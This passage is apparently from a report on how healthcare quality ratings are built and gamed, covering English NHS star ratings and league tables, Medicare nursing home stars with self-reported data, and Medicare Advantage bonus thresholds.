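Patient surveys showed longer emergency waits than the official figures did. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of their emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. By 2004/05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

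Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals falsified their records. Part of the gap could also reflect the extra staff during the measured period. But if patients' memories were about equally unreliable in both years, the rise from 69% to 77% suggests that waits really did improve, though by less than officially reported.

### Waiting lists and patients outside the targets

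In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, but other cases looked like deliberate manipulation. Five of the nine cases became known only after outsiders applied pressure.

The Audit Commission, which then audited NHS bodies, followed this up with spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found errors in at least one measure at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. US nursing homes, whose stars partly depend on data they report themselves, have had similar problems.

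The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe involved no false data. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. A parliamentary committee reported the case in 2003.

The star ratings also didn't measure most of the quality of medical treatment. Bevan and Hood cite a study of adult critical care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of that care. They add that the scandalously high death rates in children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s wouldn't have lowered the hospital's stars, because the ratings gave those deaths little or no weight.

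### How much of the improvement was real

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of trusts gamed the targets. The low figure comes from the Audit Commission, which found gaming in three of 41 trusts, and the high figure is from ambulance services, a third of which had "corrected" times. The studies covered different behaviour in different kinds of trust, so the range isn't an estimate of how common gaming was overall.

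Bevan and Hood also suspect that the stars made gaming more common. Honest managers who miss a target may be fired while those who manipulate the figures keep their jobs, so honest managers learn to manipulate them too. This is plausible, but they have no comparable figures from before the stars. The ratings can't have prompted all of the changes to waiting lists, since three trusts had been adjusting theirs for about three years or more by 2001.

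They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. The ambulance figures deserve much less trust than those for planned operations, where most of the improvement probably was genuine. Almost nobody in England waited over a year, compared with 10% to 22% of patients on lists elsewhere in the UK, and deliberate misreporting at three trusts in 41 is too rare to explain that difference. Economists also looked for damage to less closely monitored care in English hospital data and found no apparent decline. That is reassuring about care in general, but broad hospital statistics could easily miss harm on the scale of the 25 eye patients.

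One reason for the uncertainty is that no organisation systematically audited the data behind the stars, a gap Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". They suggest that ministers had little reason to look for gaming, because finding it would have undermined their own success. They propose an independent body to check performance data, more in-person inspections, including random visits, and some secrecy about exactly what will be measured and when. They compare this secrecy to the way speed cameras work. Drivers may know where a camera is, but not whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it.

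The secrecy in the last proposal would make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder for an honest trust to know what to improve, a dilemma that designers of AI tests share. The Commission for Health Improvement had published its measures and formulas in advance because trusts complained that they couldn't tell what they were aiming for or why their ratings had changed.

### Moving half the league table

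Even a trust that reported honestly could not count on a stable rank. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, built a composite rating from performance data on 117 English hospitals. They separated the variation in each measure that hospitals could control from the variation they couldn't. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which recalculate a result many times with randomly varied inputs, to test how stable each hospital's rank was.

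Random variation alone made the scores very uncertain. The ranks also depended on the weights and the rules for combining measures. Subtle changes to the method moved some hospitals by almost half the league table, or nearly 60 places in a table of 117.

The researchers tested their own composite rather than the official stars, so the study doesn't show how many trusts would have gained or lost a star. With only four possible ratings, many changes in rank would leave a trust's stars unchanged. But a change that crossed a cut point could decide whether a chief executive kept their job, and managers complained that small fluctuations in the data could alter their stars.

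### The end of the stars

The fifth and last set of ratings appeared in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). By then the scheme had attracted many criticisms besides gaming. Its measures mostly covered processes rather than patients' health, and many doctors thought the national targets distorted local priorities. Public shaming damaged staff morale and made recruitment harder. Participants in the Nuffield Trust's review also gave examples of politicians interfering directly in individual trusts' star ratings.

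The Healthcare Commission replaced the stars with the Annual Health Check, which drew on a wider range of information. It kept the old national targets but added basic standards in seven areas, including safety. Each trust's board declared publicly whether it met the standards, and inspectors visited some trusts at random and others where the data suggested a problem. Bevan and Hood worried that relying on self-assessment would widen the audit hole.

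The Annual Health Check lasted until 2009. Trusts improved on its measures, but the Nuffield Trust found no robust evidence on whether the rating caused the improvement or on what happened to care it did not measure. Nobody had recorded what the ratings cost the trusts. England had changed its rating organisations so often that none had much time to improve its method or test whether it worked.

### One rating for a whole hospital

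In November 2012 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked the Nuffield Trust whether England should bring back ratings, similar to those the inspectorate Ofsted gives schools. The Trust consulted more than 200 organisations and individuals and held focus groups with the public. It found that no independent source gave the public a comprehensive view of the quality of each provider. A rating could make providers more accountable and might help people choose a care home or family doctor.

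The Nuffield Trust was much more doubtful about a single rating for a hospital. A hospital has many departments and treats very sick people around the clock. One overall rating is unlikely to reveal a failing ward, and by the time the rating turns bad, patients have already come to harm. Sooner or later, a serious failure will come to light in a hospital rated "good" or "excellent" and discredit the rating.

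The review therefore recommended rating individual services where possible, and having a separate system to detect and investigate failures. It said that if a hospital was under investigation, a notice should appear alongside its rating. The review also warned that the more penalties depend on a rating, the more the rating distorts priorities. It advised against including financial results in a quality rating, since managers might then make bad trade-offs between money and care.

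### The league tables of 2025

The government brought back national rankings on 9 September 2025, with penalties and financial results included. According to its press release, *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards* (2025), the best trusts will get more freedom, including the right to reinvest their surpluses, while senior managers at persistently failing trusts could lose some of their pay.

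NHS England, which runs the health service, explains the calculation in its *NHS Oversight Framework*. Each trust receives a score from 1 (best) to 4 on every measure that applies to it, and the average of these scores places it in one of four segments of equal size. However, a trust in deficit can't be placed higher than segment 3. The tables rank trusts by segment and then by average score, with separate tables for hospital trusts, ambulance trusts, and mental health and community trusts.

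The cap can outweigh everything else. In 2025's second set of results, the median trust had an average score of 2.34, so a trust in deficit with an excellent average of 1.6 would rank below a trust of the same type that scored 2.3 and had no deficit. That quarter, 119 trusts counted as in deficit under the cap. Medicare's safety cap works similarly, but it protects patients from a misleading rating, whereas the English cap is meant to help the NHS recover financially.

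The result can be confusing. NHS England reports that Oxleas, a trust in south-east London, moved up a segment in the second quarter because the cap no longer applied. In the same quarter its average score worsened by 0.54 points, one of the largest deteriorations in the country, after changes in reporting greatly lengthened its list of patients waiting more than a year.

Between the first two quarters, 38 trusts changed segment. Six changed because of the financial cap and eight because of significant changes in their average score. The other 24, or 63%, had score changes that were too small to be significant under NHS England's test. Another nine trusts had significant changes in score but stayed in the same segment. Some score changes reflected changes in the data rather than in care. Birmingham Community Healthcare's score improved by 0.37 points partly or wholly because it submitted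 complete figures on urgent community care, which it hadn't done the quarter before.

NHS England is more open about uncertainty than the designers of the old stars were. It publishes a 95% confidence interval for each trust's rank, and in its example a trust near the top of the table could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. The interval is wide because the trust does very well on some measures and badly on others.

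The press release itself warns that differences between trusts ranked next to each other may be marginal and that the averages can hide poor performance in specific areas. It also notes that a quarter of trusts will always start in the bottom segment, a drawback that Medicare's safety rule shares. These cautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with a scheme that can cut managers' pay.

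NHS Providers, which represents trusts, describes the measures as mainly short-term and operational, also a common complaint about the stars. *Best and worst-performing NHS trusts in England named in new league tables* (Newton, 2025) reports experts' warnings that hospital performance is "not as simple as good or bad". NHS England has continued the tables, publishing results for the first quarter of 2026/27 on 10 September 2026.

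## Nursing home stars: self-reported data and the choices of patients

Medicare has rated US nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. It starts with an inspection, then adjusts the rating for staffing and measures of residents' health, both of which the homes at first reported themselves. Federal auditors have since found that homes leave many serious injuries out of their reports. The stars have still influenced where people go. After Medicare published them, one-star homes lost admissions and five-star homes gained them.

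### From an inspection to an overall rating

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) reports that nearly two million Americans spend part of their lives in a nursing home, for an average of 835 days. Medicare's website began describing these homes in 1998, and by 2008 it covered 19 clinical measures as well as staffing and inspections. The main goal of the star ratings was to give residents and families an easy way to understand a home's quality, according to an early CMS guide, *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009).

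Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, describe the original method. It began with three separate star ratings:

- **Health inspections.** State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and check hundreds of standards, from food storage to protection from abuse. A violation earns more points the more serious and widespread it is. Medicare adds up the last three inspections, giving recent ones more weight. In each state, the 10% of homes with the fewest points get five stars and the 20% with the most get one. Medicare divides the rest equally among two, three and four stars.
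- **Staffing.** Each home reported its staff hours for the two weeks before the inspection, and Medicare adjusted them for how much care the residents needed. Software filtered out implausible reports, but nobody verified the others.
- **Quality measures.** These were ten measures of residents' health, such as the share with pressure ulcers, and they came from assessments that the homes' own staff filled in.

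A nursing home's overall rating starts with its inspection rating. Medicare adds a star if the staffing rating is four or five stars and higher than the inspection rating, and subtracts one if the staffing rating is one star. It then adds a star if the quality rating is five stars, or subtracts one if it is one star. A home with one inspection star can gain at most one star, and homes in a federal programme for persistently poor performers can't have an overall rating above three.

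| Inspection stars | Staffing stars | Quality stars | Overall stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last row shows the effect of a cap. Medicare capped nursing homes' stars from the start, 18 years before it limited the stars of hospitals with poor safety scores. It wanted inspections to count most because independent inspectors should be more objective than the homes. But the second and third rows have the same inspection result, and one gets five stars while the other gets one because of the homes' own figures.

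Medicare ranks inspection results within each state because some states inspect more strictly than others. CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026) still sets separate cut points for each state, so a family choosing between homes in different states can't safely compare the homes' inspection stars. CMS changed other parts of the method in July 2022, when it revised the staffing and overall ratings (*Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, 2023).

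### Suspicious ratings in California

Inspection stars can't rise everywhere, because the share of homes at each star level is fixed within each state. The two self-reported ratings had no such limit at the time. In a summary of their research, Yaraghi, Han and Gopal report that the number of homes scoring high on them rose continuously. Homes inflating their data could explain the rise, but so could homes hiring more staff and taking better care of residents because Medicare had begun to rate them.

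To separate the two explanations, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) combined the ratings of 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 with the homes' financial reports and with complaints to the state's health department. According to NIHCM (2017), a health research foundation, the researchers compared complaints about homes that had the same inspection results but different overall stars. If extra stars from self-reported data reflect better care, the homes with those stars should attract fewer complaints.

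The researchers then estimated how many homes were inflating their ratings. They used homes that showed no sign of inflation to build a statistical model of the rating a home with given characteristics should have. The model gave the highest plausible rating for each remaining home, and the researchers flagged any home above it as a likely inflator. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* gives the result as at least 6% of homes, which would be about 73 in a sample of this size. Problems with self-reporting were more common at large and for-profit homes.

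This inference from patterns doesn't prove that the tagged homes inflated their figures. Nobody checked their records, and a home can beat a model's prediction because it is unusually good. The method could also miss a lot of inflation. It wouldn't tag a home that exaggerates its staffing but stays below its highest plausible rating, and if some of the homes assumed to be honest had also inflated their figures, the model's limit would be too high for all the others.

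Under a 2019 policy, Medicare slows the growth in five-star ratings without establishing whether rising scores are genuine. Every six months, it raises the cut points for the quality rating by half of the previous improvement in the average score, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit homes. If the average rises by 20 points, for example, each cut point goes up by ten. A home that reports honestly while its competitors don't may therefore lose a star even though its score hasn't changed.

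### The New York Times investigations

According to Advisory Board's *CMS' nursing home ratings offer 'a badly distorted picture' of care* (2021), the *New York Times* concluded in a March 2021 investigation that the nursing home star system, meant to condense large amounts of data into objective ratings, was misleading the public about the quality of care.

A second investigation that December looked at the part of the rating that homes don't report themselves. According to an extract published by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, the ratings had left out at least 2,700 dangerous incidents, and inspectors had been under pressure to be lenient. Inspectors in Pennsylvania complained in a 2013 survey that they had been told to be "kinder and gentler" with homes, and in 2020 California told its inspectors to act as safety consultants instead of enforcing the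 rules.

The 2,700 incidents are evidence that the inspection rating is less complete than Medicare's argument for it assumes, not that homes filed false reports. If inspectors go easy on homes, or if their findings never reach the formula, the inspection rating, the supposedly objective starting point, is wrong before any self-reported data is added. In January 2023, CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* announced that Medicare would publish violations even while homes were disputing them.

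### Payroll records

In 2018 Medicare switched from the two-week staffing reports to payroll records, which cover the whole year. Payroll records are also harder to falsify, because an auditor can compare the hours a home claims with the wages it paid.

Suppose a home usually provides 3.4 hours of care per resident per day. Its managers know the annual inspection is due soon, so they bring in extra staff and provide 4.0 hours in the two weeks before it. The home's report of 4.0 hours is true, but residents get 15% less for the rest of the year. Payroll records for a 13-week quarter that included those two weeks would show an average of about 3.5 hours. English hospitals similarly brought in extra staff when the government measured emergency waits.

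A fall in a home's figures after the switch, such as from 4.0 to 3.5 hours, could reflect false reports, temporary extra staff or differences in how the two methods count hours, so it doesn't prove that the home had lied. The distinction matters little to a resident, since the old figure was misleading in each case. The payroll method is better because Medicare doesn't have to find out which explanation is right.

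### Missing falls

The evidence on injuries is much more direct. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has compared what homes report with what hospitals bill for. The office chose falls because hospital bills provide an independent record of them. It had already used this method on home health agencies and found that they had failed to report 55% of serious falls accurately (HHS OIG, 2026).

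HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) applies the method to nursing homes. When a resident is admitted to hospital, the home must complete an assessment that records any fall with a major injury, such as a broken bone or bleeding around the brain. The hospital sends Medicare a claim with the diagnosis and often the cause of the injury. Auditors searched the claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for such falls, then looked up the home's assessment for the same resident, dated within a day of the admission.

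They found 42,236 serious falls at 12,549 homes. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of them.

| Group | Serious falls that homes didn't report |
|---|---|
| All | 43% |
| Residents staying 100 days or fewer | 54% |
| Residents staying longer | 27% |
| For-profit homes | 45% |
| Non-profit homes | 39% |
| Government homes | 33% |
| Rural homes | 31% |
| Other homes | 48% |
| One-star homes | 43% |
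| Five-star homes | 45% |

This proves that the homes' reports were badly incomplete, but not that the homes were dishonest. The auditors didn't investigate why falls were missing. A home may not know that a resident has broken a hip until the hospital takes an X-ray. The home is then supposed to correct its assessment, but busy staff could forget, or the hospital might not tell them. Rates also varied from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, and the auditors suggest that training and inspection practices in some states may produce better reporting.

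The figures for short and long stays do not fit well with the idea that homes hide falls mainly to protect their stars. Only falls among long-stay residents count towards the star rating, and homes left out half as many of those. Medicare does publish a separate rate for short stays, so homes have some reason to hide those falls too. But if the stars were the main motive, reporting would probably be worse for long-stay residents. Carelessness probably explains a good part of the missing reports. Because only long-stay falls count towards the stars, 27% is a better guide than the headline 43% to how many falls are missing from the ratings.

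Unreported falls make unsafe homes look safe. Homes with the lowest published fall rates (up to 2%) had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that the auditors found, compared with about a third for homes with the highest rates (5% or more). One large non-profit home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. It had five stars overall and a published fall rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

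HHS OIG may go too far in inferring that low published rates are likely to come from missing reports rather than fewer falls. Leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, so any group of homes with low rates will contain many that report badly. Suppose one home publishes a rate of 1.5% and leaves out two-thirds of its falls, while another publishes 6% and leaves out a third. Their true rates would be about 4.5% and 9%, so the first home would still be safer, but the gap would shrink from fourfold to twofold. This example is only illustrative, because the audit mixed short and long stays and excluded falls that didn't lead to a Medicare-funded hospital stay. HHS OIG says it can't calculate the correct rates.

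The overall star ratings were somewhat more reliable than the fall rates. Five-star homes were only two percentage points worse at reporting falls than one-star homes. According to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a companion audit that counted falls from hospital claims found that falls were more common at homes with lower stars. The overall rating therefore contained some information about falls, even though its own measure of falls was poor. Falls are one of 15 quality measures, and the quality rating changes the overall stars only when it is very high or very low.

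### Adding hospital claims

Medicare has responded by redesigning the falls measure. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), a technical report for the agency, describes a version that supplements the homes' assessments with hospital claims. It first identifies residents whose home reported a fall without a major injury but whose hospital diagnosed a major injury. It then adds falls with a major injury that appear only in the hospital claims.

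| Data used | Average share of long-stay residents with a serious fall | Homes with no serious falls |
|---|---|---|
| Homes' assessments | 3.67% | 11.61% |
| Plus hospital diagnoses for falls that homes reported | 4.17% | 8.72% |
| Plus falls found only in hospital claims | 9.36% | 1.48% |

Most of the increase comes from the last step. The falls that raised the average were largely ones with no matching record in the homes' assessments, rather than serious injuries that homes had described as minor. But the new measure also counts more kinds of injury, such as head injuries without loss of consciousness, so not all of the increase reflects bad reporting.

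The new measure is more reliable. RTI International randomly split each home's residents into halves and compared the halves' fall rates. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the halves' agreement rose from 0.34 under the old method to 0.46 under the new one. That is only moderate, so chance is still a large part of any home's result.

Other tests were less encouraging. RTI International expected homes with more staff to have fewer falls, but they had slightly more, with a correlation of 0.15. It also expected homes with many hospital admissions to have more falls, but they had slightly fewer. This may be because the measure doesn't adjust for how frail residents are. Well-staffed homes may also notice more injuries and send more residents for X-rays, the same problem that makes careful hospitals look worse on blood clots. Using hospital claims means homes no longer control what is reported,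 but these distortions remain. Hospitals also don't have to record the codes that identify a fall as the cause of an injury.

The change is coming slowly. LeadingAge Minnesota notes that some Medicare programmes already use the new falls measure but the star rating doesn't. Medicare has begun auditing medical records at selected homes. HHS OIG recommended checking the homes' data and fixing other measures with the same weakness. It still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

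One of those other measures is the share of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes have sometimes used to sedate people with dementia. Medicare leaves out residents with schizophrenia because they may need the drugs, which makes the measure easy to game. Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics. If the home records a schizophrenia diagnosis for eight of them, its rate falls from 20% to 13% (12 out of 92) without any change in prescribing.

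Medicare announced audits of these diagnoses in January 2023 and began to adjust the ratings of homes that had coded them wrongly. From January 2026 it also supplements the homes' reports of antipsychotic use with insurance claims, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

### Admissions before and after the stars

Before 2008, publishing detailed measures had little effect on which nursing homes people chose. One study that Perraillon and colleagues review found no meaningful change in homes' market shares, and another found a small shift towards homes with better scores. The stars are a good test of whether a summary works better, because Medicare published much the same information before and after introducing them, but in a different form.

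In *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016), Werner, Konetzka and Polsky studied 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 nursing homes from 2005 to 2010. They calculated the stars each home would have had before public star ratings began in December 2008, to account for what people already knew from other sources, such as a home's reputation. They also adjusted for how far away a home was and whether it had available beds.

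After the star ratings appeared, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4%. The shares of homes with two, three or four stars changed little. These are relative changes, so a one-star home that had taken 10% of local admissions would fall to 9.2%, and a five-star home of the same size would rise to 10.6%. The shifts were small, so most people evidently chose the home they would have chosen without the ratings.

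Every home received its stars at the same time, so Werner and colleagues had no unrated homes to compare with, and anything else that changed around the end of 2008 could have influenced the result. Perraillon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing homes on either side of a cut point. A home that just earns four inspection stars is almost the same as one that just misses them, so a later difference in admissions should be due to the star itself. Six months after the stars appeared, they compared 271 homes just above the four-star cut point with 194 just below it.

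| Extra star | Change in admissions, main sample | Change at homes less than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| Two instead of one | No clear effect | −3.1% |
| Three instead of two | +3.6% | +7.1% |
| Four instead of three | +4.7% | +4.9% |
| Five instead of four | +2.1% | +4.5% |

For a home with 220 admissions a year, a 4.7% increase is about ten more people. The effects were generally larger at homes with free beds, as one would expect if the stars were attracting patients. The drop at two-star homes with free beds has no obvious explanation, and the gain from a fifth star in the main sample was only weakly significant, so it's best not to rely too heavily on any one figure. But the two studies use different methods, and both find that the stars changed where some patients went.

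Homes just above and below a cut point provide nearly the same care, so people who chose the home with the extra star gained almost nothing from that choice. In the second study, though, the home gained ten admissions. This gives any home just short of another star a good reason to improve its figures, which can be cheaper than improving its care.

### Poorer residents

Better-rated homes tend to be in better-off areas. In Perraillon and colleagues' data, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered 66% of residents in one-star homes and 55% in five-star homes. Five-star homes were also fuller, with about 31% having more than 95% of beds occupied, compared with 17% of one-star homes. A poor resident who checks the ratings may therefore find that the better-rated homes are far away or have no free beds.

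Konetzka, Grabowski and colleagues (2015) studied people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, most of whom are poor. After Medicare introduced the ratings, the gap in stars between their nursing homes and other residents' homes grew. The poorer group also ended up in homes with more stars than before, but mainly because the homes they used raised their ratings, not because they chose different ones. The researchers suggest that higher Medicaid payments may be the only long-term solution, since information can't help people who have no good home within reach.

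Their study measures quality by the stars, so it has the same weakness. If some homes raised their ratings by reporting more favourable figures, their poorer residents gained even less than the ratings suggest.

Other studies support this. *The Five-Star Skilled Nursing Facility Rating System and Care of Disadvantaged Populations* (2019) found that hospitals were more likely to discharge patients from vulnerable groups to lower-rated homes. This doesn't show that the ratings caused the difference, which may well have existed before them. Fashaw-Walters, Rahman and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing the cause. They followed access to well-rated home health agencies from July 2014 to June 2017, during which similar stars were introduced for those agencies, and concluded that public reporting worsened inequities in access.

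### Hospital patients

The evidence that patients use hospital ratings is more mixed. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* cites a study by Pope, who found that a change in *US News* ranking changed the average hospital's volume of non-emergency Medicare patients by 5%. It also cites work by Chandra and colleagues showing that better hospitals gain market share. That is weaker evidence that patients use ratings, because patients and their doctors may recognise a good hospital without them. But Healthcare Economist's *Does Public Reporting Affect Patient Behavior?* reports that Baker and colleagues (2003) found little relationship between hospitals' report cards and changes in their market share in Ohio.

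These studies tested different ratings, but none tested Medicare's overall hospital stars. Patients probably respond less to stars for hospitals than for nursing homes, because those who arrive by ambulance don't choose their hospital. Patients with time to choose usually need one particular treatment, and an overall rating may not help them much in deciding where to get it.

Hu and Nerenz (2021), in *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice*, examined how much the stars help patients choose a hospital. They used the stars from February 2019, when Medicare still calculated them with the latent variable model. For the average measure in the rating, 16% of five-star hospitals were in the worst quarter nationally and 12% of one-star hospitals were in the best quarter. If the stars were unrelated to performance on a measure, both figures would be about 25%. The stars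 therefore reduce a patient's risk of choosing a hospital that is bad at a particular thing, but much of that risk remains.

In a harder test, Hu and Nerenz compared the stars with 45 measures from California and New York that weren't part of the rating, mostly death rates for particular conditions and infection rates for particular operations. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the stars correlated significantly with only four measures, three of which concerned the same type of drug-resistant bacteria. Hu and Nerenz conclude that patients can't use the stars to find the best hospital for heart surgery or a hip replacement.

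The conclusion is reasonable, though the relationship may be weak rather than absent. Before the correction, 11 of the 45 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Some comparisons covered as few as 20 hospitals, too few to detect a modest relationship. Hu and Nerenz also disclose that they work for a health system whose five hospitals Medicare rates. The earlier research they review is also mixed. Hospitals with more stars seemed to have better results in cancer surgery, but not lower death rates after keyhole abdominal surgery or procedures to open blocked heart arteries.

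If the stars contain little information about the treatment a patient needs, a patient who ignores them isn't necessarily making a mistake. Patients' low use of a rating is a failure of communication only if the rating would have helped them.

### Managers, discharge planners and insurers

Changes in admissions don't show who read the rating. In the study by Werner and colleagues, 92% of admissions were for short-term care after a hospital stay, when patients are often ill and have to decide quickly. Hospitals employ discharge planners to help these patients find a nursing home. Perraillon and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 28% of discharge planners used Medicare's nursing home website, and they think planners and doctors may be more likely than patients to use it. *Transition from hospital to nursing home*, a study from Germany, also describes how discharge planners could explain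 published quality data to older patients and their relatives. Some of the shift towards five-star homes may therefore reflect planners' advice.

Managers can respond to a rating even if no patient ever sees it. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey of US nursing home administrators, in which 80% of respondents had looked at their home's first report card. Their next steps depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Fewer than half of the administrators answered the survey, and those who cared about the scores were presumably more likely to reply. Other studies found that homes used physical restraints less and that fewer residents were in pain after Medicare began to publish these measures. Such measures generally rely on the homes' own assessments, so some of that improvement could be a change in reporting rather than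 in care.

Insurers and employers use overall ratings differently from patients. A health plan choosing hospitals for its network has to consider every kind of care its members might need, so an average across many conditions suits it better than it suits a patient with one condition. Hu and Nerenz accept that the hospital stars may be as good a basis for this choice as any other available. A plan that drops a one-star hospital can also redirect thousands of patients who have never looked at the ratings.

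## Medicare Advantage stars: bonuses tied to a threshold

Medicare also gives stars to private Medicare Advantage plans and pays bonuses for those with four or more. *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion*, an analysis by the US health policy research group KFF, estimates that the bonuses will cost at least $13.4 billion in 2026. A plan just short of four stars gets no bonus, so tiny differences in performance can be worth millions of dollars. Insurers have merged contracts to get more members over the threshold, and they have sued Medicare over measures, the score cutoffs between star levels, and a single telephone call.

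### From 43 measures to a bonus

Medicare rates its contracts with insurers rather than individual plans, and one contract can cover several plans in different parts of the country. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) explains that contracts with drug coverage have up to 43 measures, including cancer screening, members' health and the handling of appeals. CMS gives each measure one to five stars, takes a weighted average and rounds it to the nearest half star, so a contract needs an average of at least 3.75 to earn four stars.

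The bonus raises an insurer's benchmark, the most that Medicare will pay for an average member in a given county. An insurer that offers to cover people for less than the benchmark receives part of the difference, which it must spend on extra benefits or lower premiums. A four-star rating raises the benchmark by 5% in most counties and by 10% in some. Ratings of 4.5 or five stars don't raise it further, but an insurer with 4.5 stars receives a larger part of the difference.

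### Two hundred screenings and $56 million

About 24 million people are in plans that earn a bonus in 2026, according to Healthcare Dive. Dividing KFF's $13.4 billion among them gives an average of roughly $560 per member per year.

Suppose a contract has 100,000 members and its measures have a total weight of 75. Its weighted stars total 281, so its average is 281 ÷ 75, or 3.747, and it receives 3.5 stars. One measure, with a weight of one, is the share of members screened for bowel cancer. A contract needs 75% to get four stars on that measure. The insurer has screened 74% of the 20,000 members who need it, so it gets three stars.

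Screening another 200 people would have raised the insurer's rate to 75% and earned it a fourth star on that measure. The total would have been 282, the average 3.76 and the overall rating four stars. At $560 per member, the contract would have brought in about $56 million more a year, or $280,000 for each extra screening.

Real disputes involve similar amounts. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars* reports that the insurer Clover Health said the difference between its 3.5 stars and the four it wanted was worth about $120 million.

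The threshold causes most of this effect. If the bonus rose in a straight line from nothing at three stars to $560 at four, without rounding, the same 200 screenings would bring in about $750,000, which would still be a good reason to screen people. A straight-line bonus would also reward a contract for improving from 3.2 to 3.4 stars, which currently earns no bonus.

As with the hospital stars, the cut points change each year with everyone's results, so insurers can't aim at them precisely. Half became harder to reach for 2027 (Parduhn, 2026, *Half of Medicare Advantage stars thresholds harder to reach in 2027*).

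### Merging contracts

For years, an insurer could also get the bonus without improving anything. Suppose it had 80,000 members in a 3.5-star contract and 20,000 in a four-star contract. If it merged the two and kept the four-star contract, all 100,000 members would count as being in a four-star contract, and the insurer would gain about $45 million a year at today's average bonus.

This practice, called contract consolidation, gamed the ratings without requiring anyone to falsify a record or neglect a patient. It misled people choosing a plan, because the four stars they saw came from a contract that had covered only a fifth of the members.

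Congress changed the rule in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018. For mergers from 2019 onwards, the surviving contract's rating must reflect an average of the old contracts, weighted by enrolment. CMS averages the results on individual measures, but a rough calculation using overall stars gives the merged contract in the example 3.6 stars, which rounds to 3.5 and earns no bonus.

The law doesn't block every profitable merger. If the four-star contract had 80,000 members and the weaker one 20,000, the average would be 3.9, which rounds to four. The insurer would still gain a bonus for 20,000 people whose care hadn't changed.

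### What the bonuses bought

Spending on the bonuses was $3 billion in 2015 and has more than quadrupled since. Part of the increase comes from the growth of private plans. Private plans covered 32% of eligible people in 2015 and 55% in 2026, according to the July data book of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC, 2026), which advises Congress.

The share of members in bonus-earning plans also grew for much of that period, partly through consolidation, but KFF found that it fell from 75% in 2025 to 68% in 2026, the lowest since 2018. The average rating had been falling since 2022, when it was 4.37 stars, according to Becker's *Lawsuits over Medicare Advantage star ratings pile up*.

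The results of the newest ratings, which determine the bonuses for 2028, look different when counted by contract than when counted by member. The table uses CMS's figures for contracts with drug coverage.

| Ratings year | Contracts with four or more stars | Share of contracts | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 242 of 545 | 44% | 76% |
| 2025 | 214 of 521 | 41% | 64% |
| 2026 | 229 of 516 | 44% | 67% |
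| 2027 | 188 of 508 | 37% | 71% |

Between 2026 and 2027, the share of contracts with four stars fell by seven percentage points, while the share of members in those contracts rose by four points. A few very large contracts can have more members than dozens of small ones, so the share of members doesn't reliably show how many contracts are performing well.

MedPAC doesn't think the bonuses have been good value. It has long argued that the stars are an unreliable guide to the quality of care in private plans, partly because one contract can cover places that are far apart. A good rating earned mostly in one state is weak evidence about doctors in another. In March, MedPAC (2026) repeated its call to replace the bonus programme. The replacement it proposed in 2020 would use fewer measures, score plans in each local area, raise rewards gradually as scores improve instead of at a threshold, and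 pay for them with penalties on weaker plans.

The Commission also gives a higher estimate than KFF of what the bonuses cost. RISE Health's *Fewer plans, bigger pool* reports the Commission's estimate as nearly $16 billion, after adjusting for how sick the members are.

Axios' *Medicare Advantage payment debate targets quality ratings* (2026) reports mounting evidence that the stars haven't improved plan quality. The conservative think tank Paragon and politicians on the left have proposed ending the bonuses. Insurers reply that Medicare Advantage offers older people better care at lower cost. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nearly all the plans have had the same incentive and there is no obvious comparison group without bonuses. But after more than a decade of payments, it seems fair to expect better evidence from the programme's defenders.

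### One silent telephone call

Insurers have had more success in court than the hospitals that complained about their stars in 2018. In the insurers' cases, courts have mostly asked whether CMS obeyed the law and its own rules, whereas the case against Leapfrog, a private rater, depended on what it had told the public.

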